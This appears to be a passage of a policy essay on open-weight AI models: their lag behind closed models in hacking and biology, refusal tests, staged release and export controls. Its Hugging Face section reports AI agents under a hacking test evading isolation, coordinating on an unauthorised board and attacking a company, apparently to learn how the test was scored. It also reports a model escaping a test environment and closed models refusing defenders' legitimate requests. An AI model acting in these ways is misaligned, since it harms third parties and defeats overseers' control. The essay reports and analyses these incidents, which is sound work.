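| Test | Open model | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
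| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

The gap in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

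But when the best models improve suddenly, open models can be much less capable even if they are only a short time behind. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months before GLM-5.2 came out. In one of CAISI's tests, models tried to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Mythos Preview achieved 57 per cent of the possible goals and GLM-5.2 achieved 21 per cent. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

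GLM-5.2 came closer to the best models in some private tests. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that it performed as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. CAISI's tests also required models to exploit flaws, which may be why they show a larger difference.

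AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because nobody is defending them. Even so, GLM-5.2 usually stalled after about step 11 of 32. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

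### Whether open models refuse dangerous requests

SaferAI, a non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2. The Next Web reported its findings, citing the news site TechCrunch, in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI placed the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, and none of the biology tasks that could be used for good or harm. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

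CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of thirty openly malicious requests, and publicly known jailbreaks did little to change this. But the model never refused on ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software without a stated malicious purpose. These results can be reconciled with SaferAI's if SaferAI's tasks also did not state a harmful purpose. In that case, an attacker who did not state his purpose would get help from the model as released.

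CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the finding is weak evidence of how useful they would be.

None of these tests involved removing the model's safeguards, but AISI and CAISI both warn that users of open models can remove them. Stronger safeguards in GLM-5.2 would therefore have made casual misuse harder without stopping a determined user.

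### What a short gap means for limits on closed models

A government may find it easiest to restrict a few companies with closed models, but when an open model gains an ability depends mainly on its own developers. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and a law delays its public release until July. If open models are five months behind, anyone can download a model with the same ability in June. The law then protects the public for five months, and in its last month it restricts only the version that a company could have monitored.

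Customers might also move to open models while the restriction lasts, particularly because open models cost less. GLM-5.2 came out one day after the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was available without nationality checks, account monitoring or any risk of suspension, though it was not an equal replacement.

Limits on closed models can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time before open models catch up. AISI calls this gap "preparation time", much like Toner's adaptation buffer. Limiting a closed model to a small group of trusted users may also slow open competitors if their developers rely on distillation, because they can't distil a model they can't access. Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Amodei believes distillation partly explains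 why Chinese models are only a few months behind.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Both sides can cite an incident from two weeks before the letter. Attackers broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that they were probably its own AI agents, programs built on its models that can carry out long tasks without supervision.

The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face used open models in its response because closed ones refused to help.

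A closed developer's agents caused this harm, which supports the signatories' claim that closed models can be dangerous too. No outsider had to steal the weights or misuse an account. Hundreds of agents went wrong together, so one fault in a widely used model could have many effects at once. But the same could happen with a popular open model, since its users would run identical copies.

The incident does not show that publishing the weights would have been safer. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. If thousands of people had been running the same agents at home, nobody could have stopped them all. Open models can also escape from tests. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke out of one of AISI's testing environments, although it did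 not try to enter other organisations' websites.

Hugging Face's use of open models is better evidence for the claim about defenders. Investigators have to examine malicious code, and a closed model may refuse to help because their requests look like an attacker's. In an emergency, a weaker model that answers can be more useful than a better one that refuses. But a closed model with fewer filters, available to approved security teams, could also have helped Hugging Face. The company would have needed approval before the attack, since a company under attack can't wait weeks for it.

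### Options between release and secrecy

A developer can release a powerful model in stages. *Beyond the Binary* proposes several tiers of openness, with a risk assessment to decide which tier suits a model. For example, security researchers might use the model first, then customers on a monitored service, and the weights might become public only if neither group found a serious danger.

Z.ai tried a short version of this in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners tested the model during the delay. Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights.

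Two weeks is enough to warn some software makers, but many organisations need much longer to install a fix. Many victims of WannaCry had not installed one after two months. After the two weeks, anyone could download the model, including people the partners would never have approved.

Anthropic and OpenAI instead restrict their models' strongest hacking abilities to approved users. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences before similar technology became widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group can use the full abilities.

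This gives defenders a head start, but it depends on the companies choosing the right defenders. A large bank is more likely to be chosen than a small hospital or the volunteers who maintain a free program that thousands of businesses use. The head start may also last only as long as open models lag behind. If that lag is four to seven months, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. GLM-5.3 came out at the start of this period, and Axios described it as nearly as good at hacking as American AI, but did not specifically compare it to Mythos Preview.

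Developers can also publish a model after removing some dangerous abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, the founder of an AI safety company, told them that leaving material about cyberattacks out of a model's training makes misuse harder but cannot eliminate the risk.

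Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model should last better than training it to refuse, because a user then has to teach the model something it doesn't know, not just make it willing to answer. A skilled user might manage that with further training. Hacking skills are also hard to remove without hurting defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers to find flaws. Detailed knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous might be easier to leave out, because most users would never miss it.

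Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, a change for a company whose open models are among the most downloaded in the world.

### What governments had done by December 2026

An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme in which AI companies give US officials access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, White House officials told companies that the scheme would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, adds that officials might review open models later if their abilities improved sharply.

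This is nearly the opposite of what Amodei asked for. It also leaves out the models for which a mistake would be hardest to correct.

American controls on chips affect open models indirectly. A rule published on 19 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule aims to stop companies from renting abroad the chips they can't import. If the rule works, it could slow the Chinese developers who make many of the best open models. It can't affect models that people have already downloaded. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) recognises this limit and argues that such controls work only at the right chokepoints.

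China may end up restricting open weights more directly than the United States. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed that companies should need a licence to export the weights of certain models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
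- it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks among the world's ten best on a measure such as performance or number of uses.

No Chinese model had reached the first level by October, but four had reached the second. Models that were already public would be exempt, as would access to a model through a website or app.

These limits are a poor guide to danger. A developer could publish a model just below two trillion parameters, and a model could rank in the top ten because it is popular. The ranking also changes as the field improves, so the eleventh-best model in a few years could be far more dangerous than the best today. According to ChinaTalk, this part of the proposal is mainly meant to protect valuable technology, which would explain the choice of tests.

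Another part of China's proposal is closer to the kind of threshold under debate. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The proposal was still a draft when Akin described it on 20 November, but exporters already had to register. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly, so the government did not seem to be stopping open releases altogether.

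In the United States, companies were still campaigning against possible restrictions in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Hacking

Open-weight models are now good enough at hacking to be useful to criminals. CrowdStrike, a security company that had signed the July letter, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This does not show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

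The evidence does not show that these models let one user devastate a civilisation, or come close to doing so. GLM-5.2 could not finish AISI's simulated attack on an undefended company network, and a continent's electricity supply would be a much harder target. GLM-5.3 is stronger, but Z.ai's decision to publish it after two weeks is weak evidence either way about how much harm it can do. It is easier to imagine an attacker crossing a lower threshold, such as California's $1 billion in damage, with the help of an open model.

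Society can also recover from most cyberattacks and learn from them, so the signatories' argument is fairly strong here. The restriction easiest to justify is delaying the open release of the strongest models by months, long enough for defenders to use them first and for software makers to distribute fixes.

If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model would match Astra between January and April 2027. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for hacking. Before anyone publishes an open model that capable, it would be worth testing whether it can break into well-defended infrastructure, where an attack could kill people.

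### Biology

The evidence about biology is much more limited. AISI measured only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions, not whether its answers would help anyone in a laboratory. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on biology tasks, but doing well on such tasks is different from producing a weapon.

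The 2025 trial with novices found no clear benefit from the best closed models of that time. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 suggests that open models have since overtaken those closed models in general ability, so the trial can't show that today's open models are safe. But no published evidence shows that an open model has given a novice the ability to start a pandemic. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' biological ability would "soon" reach the point where it could do harm, which implies that he thought it had not yet reached that point.

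The argument for testing models before release is still stronger for biology than for hacking, because defences against a pandemic take years to build and the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

A developer could reduce this risk without withholding the weights of every model. It could leave the most dangerous biological knowledge out of training and, before publishing the weights, run a laboratory trial to measure how much the model helps people with some scientific education. Governments could require every DNA manufacturer to screen its orders. If the model helped participants substantially and screening still had large gaps, the developer would have good reason to offer the model only through a monitored service.
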